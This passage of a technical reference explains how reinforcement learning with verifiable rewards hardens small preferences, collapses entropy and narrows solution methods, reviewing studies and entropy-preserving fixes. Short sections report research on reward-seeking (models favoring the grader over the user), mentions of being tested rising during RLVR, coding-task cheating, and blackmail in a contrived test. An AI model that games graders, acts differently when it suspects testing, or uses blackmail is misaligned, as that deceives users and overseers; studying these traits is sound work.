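In the hint experiment, a single answer doesn't reveal whether the model copied the hint or solved the problem, so penalizing agreement with the hint would also penalize correct answers. If hints are right 75% of the time and a model that ignores them is right 40% of the time, its answers that agree with the hint are correct 86% of the time, and its other answers 15% of the time. Canceling the reinforcement of agreement would take a penalty of about 0.7, which would reduce the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.3 whenever the hint was also correct. If the penalty exceeded 1, training would discourage the right answer on those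 questions. Soubki and colleagues needed two versions of each question to measure the difference between copying and solving.

A penalty is easier to apply to a trait that is visible in the text, such as language, but even a tiny penalty could push the trait toward 0% instead of holding it at its original rate. In a group where every answer is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would magnify the penalty, just as it magnifies a tiny bonus.

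### Traits that reinforcement learning barely changes

If a trait has almost no covariance with ω, the update leaves its rate almost unchanged. The covariance is close to zero when training responses with the trait succeed about as often as those without it, or when nearly all responses have the trait or nearly all lack it, since there is then little variation to select from. For example, a model's answers to arithmetic problems should rarely differ in whether they refuse a dangerous request, so direct selection on refusals would be close to zero. Training on arithmetic could still affect refusals through shared weights.

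Like a small reward advantage, a weak covariance can harden a preference if it lasts, but a short experiment could miss the effect. Suppose 55% of answers have a trait, half of all answers are correct, and the trait's correlation with correctness is 0.02. Answers with the trait are then correct about two percentage points more often than answers without it. With the natural gradient and a learning rate of 0.1, 20 steps would raise the trait rate by only one percentage point, which would be hard to detect.

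Google DeepMind's June 2026 research update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, provides evidence that RL plays a limited role. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through the remaining training stages, including RL.

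The comparison covered several kinds of behavior:

- decisions in alignment dilemmas, and signs that the model knew it was being tested
- refusals of harmless requests and unsafe responses to harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm
- various behaviors in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts

The results for the two kinds of model were very similar. Google DeepMind concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, which the researchers had not expected. They warned that this might not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

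This is strong evidence that RL doesn't have to reshape every trait, since it comes from large production models. But the tests measured safety behavior, not choices of method, format or language, which vary more among answers to the problems used in RLVR. The final scores could also be similar because changes at different stages canceled out.

SFT examples can carry traits from earlier training. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing model-generated responses with undesirable properties from the SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly. It analyzes three traits it calls hereditary, which the SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If an earlier model's traits had hardened during RL, its responses could pass them on through SFT, much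 as OpenAI found creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5. The Gemini comparison can't rule this out, because it removed RL only from the current model's training.

A smaller piece of contrary evidence concerns reward-seeking, a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards instead of the intended task. OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a test for it, in which they trained models on invented documents about coding styles. According to the documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority (the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation) favors ordinary loops. The model can't satisfy both, so its choice shows whose preference it follows. Applying the test to checkpoints from different stages of RLVR shows whether the choice shifts toward the grader.

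vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Weak covariance could explain this result. If a program checks only the final answer, a model that wants to satisfy the grader and a model that wants to solve the problem will usually write equally successful answers, so the reward has little reason to favor the first. It would favor reward-seeking mainly on tasks where the grader accepts something that the user wouldn't. However, vigji tested one model family in a project for a training course, and Olmo's RLVR may also have been too short or too different from the original training to produce the effect.

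*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* found that the same model family did change in how often its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Such remarks were rare during pretraining, at about 1%, then increased substantially during SFT, fell sharply during DPO and increased again during RLVR. They were also roughly twice as common in OLMo-3.1-32B-Think as in OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had the same training data and differed only in having about three fewer weeks of RLVR. Longer reasoning might account for some of the increase by giving the model more opportunities to mention a test. Measuring the covariance between such remarks and correct answers at successive checkpoints would show whether RLVR reinforced the remarks because of that correlation.

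## Whether the abandoned behavior can be recovered

Suppose training has made method A so dominant on the two-number problem that method B no longer appears in a test. The model may still be able to use B. It has to start the method and then carry it out, so

P(correct answer by B) = P(starting B) × P(finishing correctly after starting B)

If B's correct answers make up 0.08% of the total, the model might start B in 0.1% of its answers and finish 80% of those correctly. It might also start B in 40% of its answers and almost always fail. Supplying the beginning of a B solution and letting the model continue helps to tell three states apart:

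| State of method B | In ordinary sampling | After B's opening is supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The model still uses it at a low rate | Appears in a large enough sample | The model often finishes correctly |
| The model can perform it but almost never starts it | Practically absent | The model often finishes correctly |
| The model cannot perform it | No correct solutions | The model fails |

The boundary between the top two rows depends on the number of samples, because a softmax policy never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

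### Why training stops correcting itself

If the model uses B in 0.1% of its answers, the probability that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one B solution is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. The other 99.2% of groups can't be used to compare B with A.

A correct B solution can also be reinforced only if its group contains a failure, because identical rewards make every advantage zero. If the model solves the problem 99% of the time, only about one group in 1,800 contains both. Such a group typically has one B solution, six correct A solutions and one failure. All seven correct answers get the same advantage, so if each method has its own logit, A's rises six times as much as B's, and A's lead grows.

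B becomes more likely again on average only if it earns more reward than A, and even then the recovery is slow. Suppose B is always correct and A is correct 80% of the time. With the ordinary gradient, a learning rate of 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, B needs about 20 steps to rise from 45% to 50%. It needs about 2,700 steps to reach 50% from 1%, and about 25,000 from 0.1%. The natural gradient would take about 350 steps from 0.1%, but this is an average, and most groups would contain no B.

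Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how much the rewards in a group vary. If a share r of the group is correct, the variance of its right-or-wrong rewards is r(1 − r). Averaged over groups of g independent rollouts, each correct with probability p, this becomes

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

All the rewards in a group are identical with probability (1 − p)^g + p^g. For groups of eight, the two formulas give:

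| Success rate | Expected reward variance | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 18.7% | 0.133 | 19% |
| 8.3% | 0.067 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.017 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 99.2% |

The formulas are symmetric, so a success rate of 98% gives the same values as 2%. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages in every group with mixed rewards have a variance of 1, so the last column matters more than the middle one. Larger groups help only in proportion to their size. With 32 rollouts, half the groups have identical rewards at a success rate of 2.1%.

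Replacing p with B's trait rate gives the expected variation in method within a group, which falls from 0.217 at a 55/45 split to 0.0009 when B's rate is 0.1%. The rewards on this problem would do little to revive B, but updates on other problems could still do so through shared weights, and a KL penalty could raise B's rate again.

### A model that reinforcement learning failed to improve

Aphale and Liu tested how lost variety affects later training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on solutions to 5,000 programming problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight and three random seeds. The version with the most fine-tuning started with the highest pass@1, at 18.7%, compared with 15.1% for the version with the least. But during reinforcement learning its pass@10 peaked at 48%, while that of the least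 fine-tuned version peaked at 81%.

In one seed, the most fine-tuned version's pass@1 fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, all samples would get the same reward in about 85% of groups. Pass@10 fell from 53% to 18% over the same period but recovered to 33% by step 400, so the model was not completely stuck. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%, reached similar results regardless of how much it was fine-tuned.

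Identical rewards within a group can explain why a collapsed model learns slowly, but not why it collapsed. At the initial success rate of 18.7%, only about a fifth of groups would have identical rewards, and a group without a gradient doesn't itself make the model worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay, which shrinks the weights, caused further damage. They measured success on 40 test problems, but the gradients came from other problems chosen for moderate difficulty.

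Their attempted fixes cast more doubt on the explanation. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the peak pass@10 from 53% to 46%. They also tried label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the whole vocabulary during fine-tuning. It raised the initial pass@1 to 60%, a level at which fewer than 2% of groups would have identical rewards, yet pass@10 peaked at 21% during GRPO. Something other than a shortage of mixed groups must have caused that failure. The final differences were also smaller than the peaks suggest. With 128 samples per problem, the least fine-tuned version ended at 60% and the most fine-tuned at 55%.

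### Unused openings in Countdown

Testing whether a model can still use an abandoned method is easiest when every possible method is known. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Zhou and Li used a program to list every valid solution and grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. Both solutions above open with "4 ×".

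They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also evaluated public checkpoints from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version. Their main measure was solution coverage, the share of a problem's valid solutions that appear at least once in 320 answers.

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 5.1% | 28.5% | 12.1% | 42.9% |
| Pass@256 | 59.6% | 38.5% | 75.0% | 62.1% |
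| Solution coverage | 33.7% | 11.1% | 46.7% | 26.8% |

The PPO run used one rollout per prompt, so coverage can shrink even without groups whose advantages cancel. The comparison starts at step 50 because the untrained model rarely followed the answer format. That model's coverage was only 9.7%, so the final model had less variety than the step-50 checkpoint but not less than the untrained model. Coverage also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems that the model solved at both checkpoints, so the loss wasn't limited to problems it had stopped solving.

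To locate the change, Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to a set of valid solutions written by their program. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, the log probability fell by 4.50 nats per token up to the first operator and by 0.28 nats per token after it. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token, respectively.

These ratios of 16 and 11 overstate the contrast, since more tokens come after the operator than before it. In total, the PPO model's log probability fell by 8.5 nats before the operator and 3.1 after it. The program's wording may also have been unnatural for the model. At step 25, the token that changed most already had a typical probability of about 0.02%, which is far too low if the model were simply choosing among three or four numbers.

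Zhou and Li tested recovery more directly by giving the model an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and letting it continue. At step 275 of the PPO run, this raised the share of answers that correctly solved the problem with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Part of the increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to choose the opening. But 21.2% is three times the share of possible continuations that reach the target (7.0%), and nearly twice the model's success rate from supplied openings at step 50 (11.3%). Between those steps, the model became better at finishing these solutions, even as it started a narrower range of them.

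The results were weaker in the GRPO run. Supplying an opening raised the rate of correct solutions with that opening from 10.4% to 18.8%, but lowered the overall success rate from 43% to 35%.

Zhou and Li also looked at 28 openings that the PPO model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the step-275 model finished 53% of its attempts correctly and the step-50 model 48%, a difference within the margin of error. These openings belong in the middle row of the table of states, because the model could still use them but had practically stopped producing them on its own.

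A broader set of 276 unused openings had an average success rate of 8.7%. The model could therefore return easily to openings it had recently used, but not to every valid one.

The same test on ordinary mathematics gave higher success rates. Zhou and Li selected opening calculations that Qwen2.5-7B had used before RLVR but that a trained version did not use in 64 attempts. When given one of these calculations, the trained model reached the correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. The supplied calculation completes part of the solution, and 64 attempts cannot rule out a low rate of use, but the results suggest that many unused approaches remain available.

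One GSM8K problem, about baking cookies, closely resembles the choice between methods A and B. Before RLVR, the model worked backward from the final number of cookies in 10 of its 59 correct answers. Afterward, it did so in none of 64 answers, and it set up the same algebraic equation in 53 of them.

### Recovering variety from an earlier checkpoint

A user who doesn't know the missing opening cannot supply it. Zhou and Li therefore tried other ways of recovering variety from the final PPO model, using 64 answers to each of 100 problems:

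| Change | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Averaging layers 20–28 with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Taking half the answers from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the weights of the later layers with their values from step 50 raised coverage by 37% without measurable loss of accuracy, but coverage remained low. This method works only if the developer has kept the earlier checkpoint. Using the earlier model for half the answers recovered more solutions but lost much of the accuracy gained in training.

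Raising the temperature did not restore coverage to its step 50 level of 33.7%. Across 20 sampling settings, with 320 answers per problem, the best coverage was 19.4%, at a temperature of 2.0 and with a filter against very improbable tokens. Zhou and Li also tried dividing the attempts evenly among all the openings that could lead to a solution. This raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary sampling at step 275 but made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own. This method requires a program that can identify in advance which openings can work.

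### Swapping tokens between the two models

Meng and colleagues raised a base model's accuracy to that of its RLVR-trained version by taking fewer than 4% of the tokens from the trained model. They also did the reverse, generating answers with the trained model but using the base model's tokens at the positions where the two models' predictions differed most.

On AIME 2024, swapping in about 29 such tokens per answer lowered the SimpleRL model's accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly that of the base model. The *DAPO* model had changed more, and lowering its accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5% took about 173 tokens, or 10% of an answer. Swapping about 280 of the *DAPO* model's tokens into the base model's answers raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swapped tokens, so the gains did not depend on any single token.

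Most of the tokens that the trained models came to prefer were already plausible before training. Where the two models' predictions clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for *DAPO* and 90% for SimpleRL. For *DAPO*, the base model gave only about 5% of these tokens a probability below 1%.

RLVR in these models therefore mostly reordered existing options. That makes recovery plausible, but a token can still rank second when its probability is too low for it to appear in sampling. Meng and colleagues also needed both models at every step to decide which tokens to swap, and they measured accuracy, not whether a particular method came back.

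### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

A related dispute is about whole problems and relies mostly on pass@k. In April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, questioned whether RLVR gives models new abilities. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, trained models do better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but worse when k, the number of attempts, is large.

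Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen to 54%, but its pass@64 has dropped to 60%.

In July 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that training on a model's own samples cannot discover an answer that the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so in practice discovery depends on whether the answer is likely enough to appear during training.

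They also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after *ProRL*, an unusually long RLVR procedure designed to prevent entropy collapse. On six mathematics benchmarks, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the model solved 59 problems only before training and 3 only afterward. On five other benchmarks, with 2,048 attempts per problem, it solved 76 only before training and 23 only afterward. If luck in sampling had caused these differences, gains and losses should have been about equally common.

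*ProRL* (2025) had argued the opposite. According to Wu and colleagues, it responded that the earlier studies concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where the base models may already have been overtrained. On puzzles that were difficult for the base model, long training with controlled entropy raised pass@k even at large k. Wu and colleagues confirmed this for some tasks, including a graph-coloring puzzle that the trained model almost always solved while the base model struggled even with many attempts, but they found losses on other puzzles.

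Zhou and Li's results also vary with the model and the starting point. RLVR hardly changed the average pass@64 of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks (75.4% before, 76.0% after) but raised that of OLMo-3 7B from 78.4% to 82.8%. In their PPO run on Countdown, pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5% after step 50 but stayed above its value before training, 22.8%, which was low largely because the untrained model got the format wrong.

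Pass@k at very large k also gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right answer 99.97% of the time. When only the base model "solves" a problem, the trained model may therefore not have lost any ability to reason. Zhou and Li cite research that evaluated the reasoning as well as the answers and found that RLVR could expand what models solve.

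The evidence does not support a general rule that RLVR either narrows or expands a model's abilities. This dispute matters less than it seems for hardened preferences, because a model can lose most of its methods while still solving nearly all the same problems. Zhou and Li sampled 256 answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems. RLVR reduced the average number of different first calculations per problem from 9.0 to 2.2, while pass@256 fell only from 100% to 97.5%.

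### How many samples a test needs

Rearranging the earlier formula for a behavior that never appears in a sample gives the number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior with rate r at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

This is about 300 answers for a behavior at 1%, 3,000 at 0.1% and 30,000 at 0.01%. A test with 64 answers would detect a behavior at 0.1% only 6% of the time. In a million answers from a deployed model, the same behavior would appear about 1,000 times.

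Seeing a behavior once is also not enough to measure its rate. To get a standard error of a tenth of the rate, testers need to see the behavior about 100 times, which takes about 100,000 answers if the rate is 0.1%. They can spread the answers over many prompts, but the result is then an average rate across those prompts. One answer to each of 3,000 prompts could easily miss a behavior that appears on only a few of them.

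Supplying the opening of method B takes much less sampling. If the model then finishes B correctly half the time, ten attempts would almost certainly include a success. This shows whether the model can carry out B, but not how often it would use B without the supplied opening.

A failed attempt to bring B back is weaker evidence, because the model may need a more specific opening. When Zhou and Li supplied a number and an operation in six different wordings, the PPO model's success rate stayed between 27% and 35%. In a separate test, the model retried a problem after a failed attempt, and supplying the first number without an operation had no effect.

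## What entropy-preserving methods change

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop entropy from collapsing. Most change how training treats individual tokens, while a smaller group rewards variety among correct answers. Maintaining entropy doesn't necessarily preserve the 55/45 split between methods A and B, because average token entropy can stay level while a preference hardens.

The papers in this section measured entropy, accuracy, pass@k and, in a few cases, the variety of correct solutions. None of them followed a slight preference between two equally good behaviors through training. The predictions about the 55/45 split are therefore inferences from each method's rule. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

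### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus adds αH to the quantity that training maximizes, where H is the policy entropy and α is the weight of the bonus. Suppose one token decides between two methods, and A earns δ more than B. Training then maximizes

pδ − α × [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of method A. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = α ln(p / (1 − p)), and therefore

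odds of A at the optimum = exp(δ/α)

With a reward gap of δ = 0.01 and an entropy bonus coefficient of α = 0.01, the odds settle at 2.7 to 1, a split of 73/27. With α = 0.001, they settle at about 22,000 to 1, so a coefficient much smaller than the reward gap hardly limits the preference.

If the rewards are equal, the optimum is 50/50 for any α. A KL penalty would keep the original 55/45, but an entropy bonus doesn't depend on where the model started. This matters more for strong preferences that developers want to keep. Suppose a model answers in the user's language 95% of the time and in one other language the rest of the time, and the checker ignores language. At the optimum with the bonus, the model would use the other language in half of its answers.

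The pull toward 50/50 is weak. With the ordinary gradient, a learning rate of 0.1 and α = 0.01, halving the log-odds of a 55/45 split takes about 1,400 steps. Meanwhile, A's head start keeps growing as long as the model still makes mistakes. Without division by the standard deviation, this growth and the pull toward 50/50 roughly cancel when the failure rate equals α. In the earlier example, where the model at first solves the problem 10% of the time, A's share at 99% success would be about 80% with this bonus, compared with 83% without it.

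The entropy bonus also evens out the probabilities of tokens, not methods. If method A can open with "Let" or "Set" and method B only with "Try", and both earn equal rewards, the bonus pushes each word toward a probability of one third, which gives A 67%.

Unsuitable tokens gain probability too. Suppose there are 100,000 of them at some position, and each would lower the expected reward by 0.1. With an entropy weight of α = 0.01, each is only 0.005% as probable as the right token, but together they are 4.5 times as probable. At half that weight, their total falls to 0.02% of the right token's probability. This sensitivity may explain why a fixed weight is hard to choose. According to Jin and colleagues, a large weight makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect.

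The adaptive bonus used to hold entropy near its starting level has no fixed weight. It applies only while entropy is below a target, and its weight grows by a set amount after each step below the target and shrinks after each step above it. However, the target is for average entropy across all tokens, which barely falls when one choice hardens. Slightly more varied wording elsewhere would offset that drop.

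Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, add a practical objection: an exact bonus needs the logits of the entire vocabulary in memory. Their alternative, REPO, needs only the log probability of the sampled token. It replaces the advantage A with

A − β × (ln p − average ln p at that position)

so that likely tokens lose some of their advantage and unlikely ones gain some. They show that one version, REPO-D, is equivalent to an entropy bonus. In the two-method case, it therefore has the same optimum, with β in place of α.

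The experiments used REPO-R, a version that takes less compute and sets β to a factor ζ times the size of the advantage. ζ was capped at 0.05, which is too small to stop an initial preference from growing. When nearly all answers are correct, plain GRPO reinforces A and B in the ratio 0.55 to 0.45. With ζ at its maximum, the ratio is 0.5475 to 0.4525. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and so is the correction.

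REPO adjusts its strength, ζ, automatically. After each round of rollouts, it doubles ζ if entropy is below its initial level and halves ζ if entropy is above that level. It can also make ζ negative to lower entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks by operating simulated apps. Training with GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%, while training with REPO-R held it steady and produced higher scores. A checkpoint's accuracy was related to how much entropy the model had kept over the whole run. Runs that differed in entropy only during the final steps had about the same accuracy.

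They also tested whether a model could still learn a second task by taking the best Qwen3-8B checkpoint from one of the two tasks and training it on the other, with three random seeds. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with REPO-R or *DAPO* kept improving. This is some of the best evidence that preserving entropy has practical value, but it doesn't show which behaviors survived the first stage.

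The highest AppWorld scores came from training Qwen3-32B using RLOO without explicit entropy control. Training was strictly on-policy, with one update per batch, and the model scored 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one. In that setting, avoiding repeated updates on old data helped at least as much as correcting for their effects.

### A higher sampling temperature

Sampling at a higher temperature during training makes rollouts more varied without changing the reward or the update rule. Luo and colleagues say that this only delays entropy collapse, but they report no experiment testing this.

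The two-method example supports them. Sampling at a temperature of 2 cuts method A's lead in the rollouts from 10 percentage points to 5, so training widens the lead more slowly but still widens it. If A also earns slightly more reward, that difference favors A at any temperature.

### Clip-Higher

*DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, a change called Clip-Higher. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 in one batch. If it rose by the maximum each time, it would pass 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22.

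Clip-Higher should have almost no effect on a 55/45 split. The probability of "Try" would have to rise from 45% to 54% in one round to reach even the usual limit. Clip-Higher matters more once method B has become rare and a correct B answer turns up in a group. It then allows a larger increase in that answer's token probabilities, but it doesn't make such an answer more likely to turn up in the first place. It also allows the same increase for every rare token in a correct answer, whether or not the token is useful. It doesn't change the reward, so if A earns slightly more, training still favors A.

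Xu and colleagues point out that Clip-Higher has no effect in strictly on-policy training, because the policy being updated is the one that produced the rollouts, so no token's probability ratio reaches a clipping limit.

Reports conflict on how Clip-Higher affects entropy. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, it raised entropy above its starting level, and more updates per batch made entropy rise faster. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a wider clipping range encouraged exploration only temporarily before entropy fell quickly. Petrenko and colleagues found that *DAPO*'s entropy grew uncontrollably in some runs and collapsed in others.

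They trace part of the disagreement to rounding. Training software often stores log probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Its steps are 1/32 wide near −4.6, the log probability of a token with a 1% chance. The clipping rule uses a probability ratio, computed as the exponential of the difference between two such numbers. Rounding errors are equally likely in both directions, but the exponential enlarges the upward errors more, so the computed ratio is slightly too high on average. Tokens therefore reach the upper limit more often and the lower one less often, the opposite of Clip-Higher's intended effect.

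In one setting, Petrenko and colleagues removed this rounding and switched training to float16, a more precise 16-bit format. *DAPO*'s entropy then rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Since they made both changes together, the comparison doesn't separate their effects. For a token with a 1% probability, the average bias from rounding is only about 0.01%. The switch to float16 may have mattered more, because it also brought the probabilities computed during sampling and training closer together.

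Petrenko and colleagues developed ADAPO to control the growth by adjusting the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.32. ADAPO raises the limit by 5% when entropy is below its initial level and lowers the limit by 5% when entropy is above it. It kept entropy steady and scored higher than *DAPO*, but it has the same weakness as Clip-Higher for a 55/45 split.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues used their covariance result to design two methods. Both score each sampled token by multiplying the deviations of its log probability and its advantage from their batch averages. Clip-Cov ignores the updates from a small random selection of high-scoring tokens. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring tokens.

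These rules would rarely affect the choice between A and B. If token entropy averages 0.3 nats, sampled tokens have an average log probability of −0.3. "Let", at 55%, and "Try", at 45%, have log probabilities of −0.60 and −0.80. Both are below average, so in a correct answer both products are negative and neither token qualifies.

If A's share had already reached 90%, its product in a group with six correct answers out of eight would be about 0.11. The largest products in the measurements described earlier averaged more than 5. A likely token's product is at most 0.8 here, because its log probability is at most zero and no advantage in a group of eight exceeds 2.65.

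Products above 5 must therefore come from very improbable tokens in wrong answers. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov mainly keep training from making these tokens even less probable. This can raise average entropy considerably while A's head start, or a small reward advantage, continues to harden the preference.

### Reweighting updates

Jin and colleagues proposed giving tokens with positive advantages a smaller weight, λ, because they consider these tokens the main cause of collapse. In the version that did best, λ starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at least 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 otherwise.

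In the earlier model with two correct methods and one way to fail, λ doesn't change how far the preference hardens. Penalizing a failure raises each method's logit in proportion to its probability, so A gains more than B. On average, reinforcing correct answers moves the three logits in the same proportions. λ therefore changes only the speed of training, and A's share at 99% success is 83% for any λ.

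A low λ could still reduce the role of chance. When training only penalizes failures, it doesn't matter which method happened to appear in a small group's correct rollouts. But real models may not follow this prediction, because the average formula also failed to explain why training only on positive or only on negative advantages led to such different entropies.

If A earns a bonus of 0.01 on a problem that the model always solves, B's answers get negative advantages, so training pushes the model away from B even with λ at 0.

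Luo and colleagues' method, STARE, also uses surprisal. Among the tokens with positive advantages, it selects the least probable 10% and multiplies their weight by 1.1 whenever average entropy is below 0.3 nats. If this selection includes "Try" but not "Let", B's share of the reinforcement rises from 0.45 to 0.495, still less than A's 0.55. If it includes both words, A's lead grows faster.

OPEFO rescales the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it so that their total effects cancel in each batch. If the increases add up to 60 and the decreases to 100, it multiplies the increases by 1.25 and the decreases by 0.75, which makes both 75. Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO performed best of the methods they compared on six mathematics benchmarks and kept entropy the most stable. Because the balance covers the whole batch, higher entropy on one kind of token can offset the loss of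 a solution method elsewhere.

### Accuracy and coding scores

Jin and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training every run only on mathematics. The middle columns show averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last shows average accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics pass@64 | Programming accuracy |
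|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
| Ignoring random positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |

The methods at least tripled entropy but changed mathematics accuracy by less than two percentage points. Pass@64 rose by about two to five points. The simple control in the last row, which ignores updates from a few randomly chosen positive-advantage tokens, performed nearly as well as the more elaborate rules.

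Programming accuracy was clearly lower in every run that kept more entropy. Pass@64 on the same benchmark stayed between 32% and 35%, so these models could still solve about as many problems given 64 attempts, but a user who takes one answer would get a correct one less often.

Entropy-Adv adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration, but Jin and colleagues found that it made the collapse worse, with a final entropy of 0.017 nats. Its mathematics accuracy was 45.5%, slightly above GRPO's.

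STARE showed larger gains in longer training. In runs of up to 5,000 steps on the same base model, it reached 44.2% on AIME 2024. An improved version of GRPO reached 37.1%, and its accuracy stopped rising around step 1,000. Preserving entropy may matter more when training continues long after ordinary GRPO would have stalled.

### Rewarding rare groups of correct answers

Methods that compare whole answers come closer to the choice between A and B. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, start from the winner-take-all equation for correct methods and change the advantages to counteract it. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, processes the correct rollouts for each prompt, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. If there are K clusters, a rollout from a cluster with a share y of the correct answers gets an extra advantage of

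λ × (1 / (K y) − 1)

For a 55/45 split and λ = 1.5, the bonus is −0.14 for A and +0.17 for B. The bonuses average zero over the correct answers. A further adjustment to incorrect answers keeps accuracy rising about as fast as under GRPO.

The bonus multiplies the rate at which the mixture changes by 1 − λ̃, where λ̃ depends on λ and on the model's success rate. At λ̃ = 1, the change stops and a 55/45 split stays at 55/45. Above 1, the direction reverses and the split moves toward 50/50. With s as the success rate, and ignoring the small adjustment for incorrect answers,

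λ̃ ≈ λ × √(s / (1 − s))

If λ stayed at 1.5, the reversal would happen when the model solved 31% of its attempts. Keeping the original mixture would require lowering λ as the model improves, to 1 at 50% success and 0.33 at 90%. G²RPO could in principle preserve a slight preference, but it is usually meant to spread answers evenly.

A small reward gap can still matter because G²RPO adds its bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the model always solves the problem and A earns 0.01 more reward. With large groups and λ = 1.5, the split settles at about 78/22, as it would for any gap above zero. Without the division, the split would settle at 50.2/49.8 with the same 0.01 gap.

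G²RPO also cannot bring back a method that training no longer samples. If all the correct answers in a group use method A, they form one cluster and the bonus is zero.

Rad and colleagues trained two models on 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per prompt:

| Model and measure | Before RL | GRPO | G²RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AIME 2025 accuracy | 38.7% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
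| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: clusters of correct answers per prompt | 2.35 | 1.97 | 6.40 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: chance that two correct answers share a cluster | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base: AIME 2025 accuracy | 9.2% | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base: clusters of correct answers per prompt | 3.36 | 1.45 | 10.25 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base: chance that two correct answers share a cluster | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

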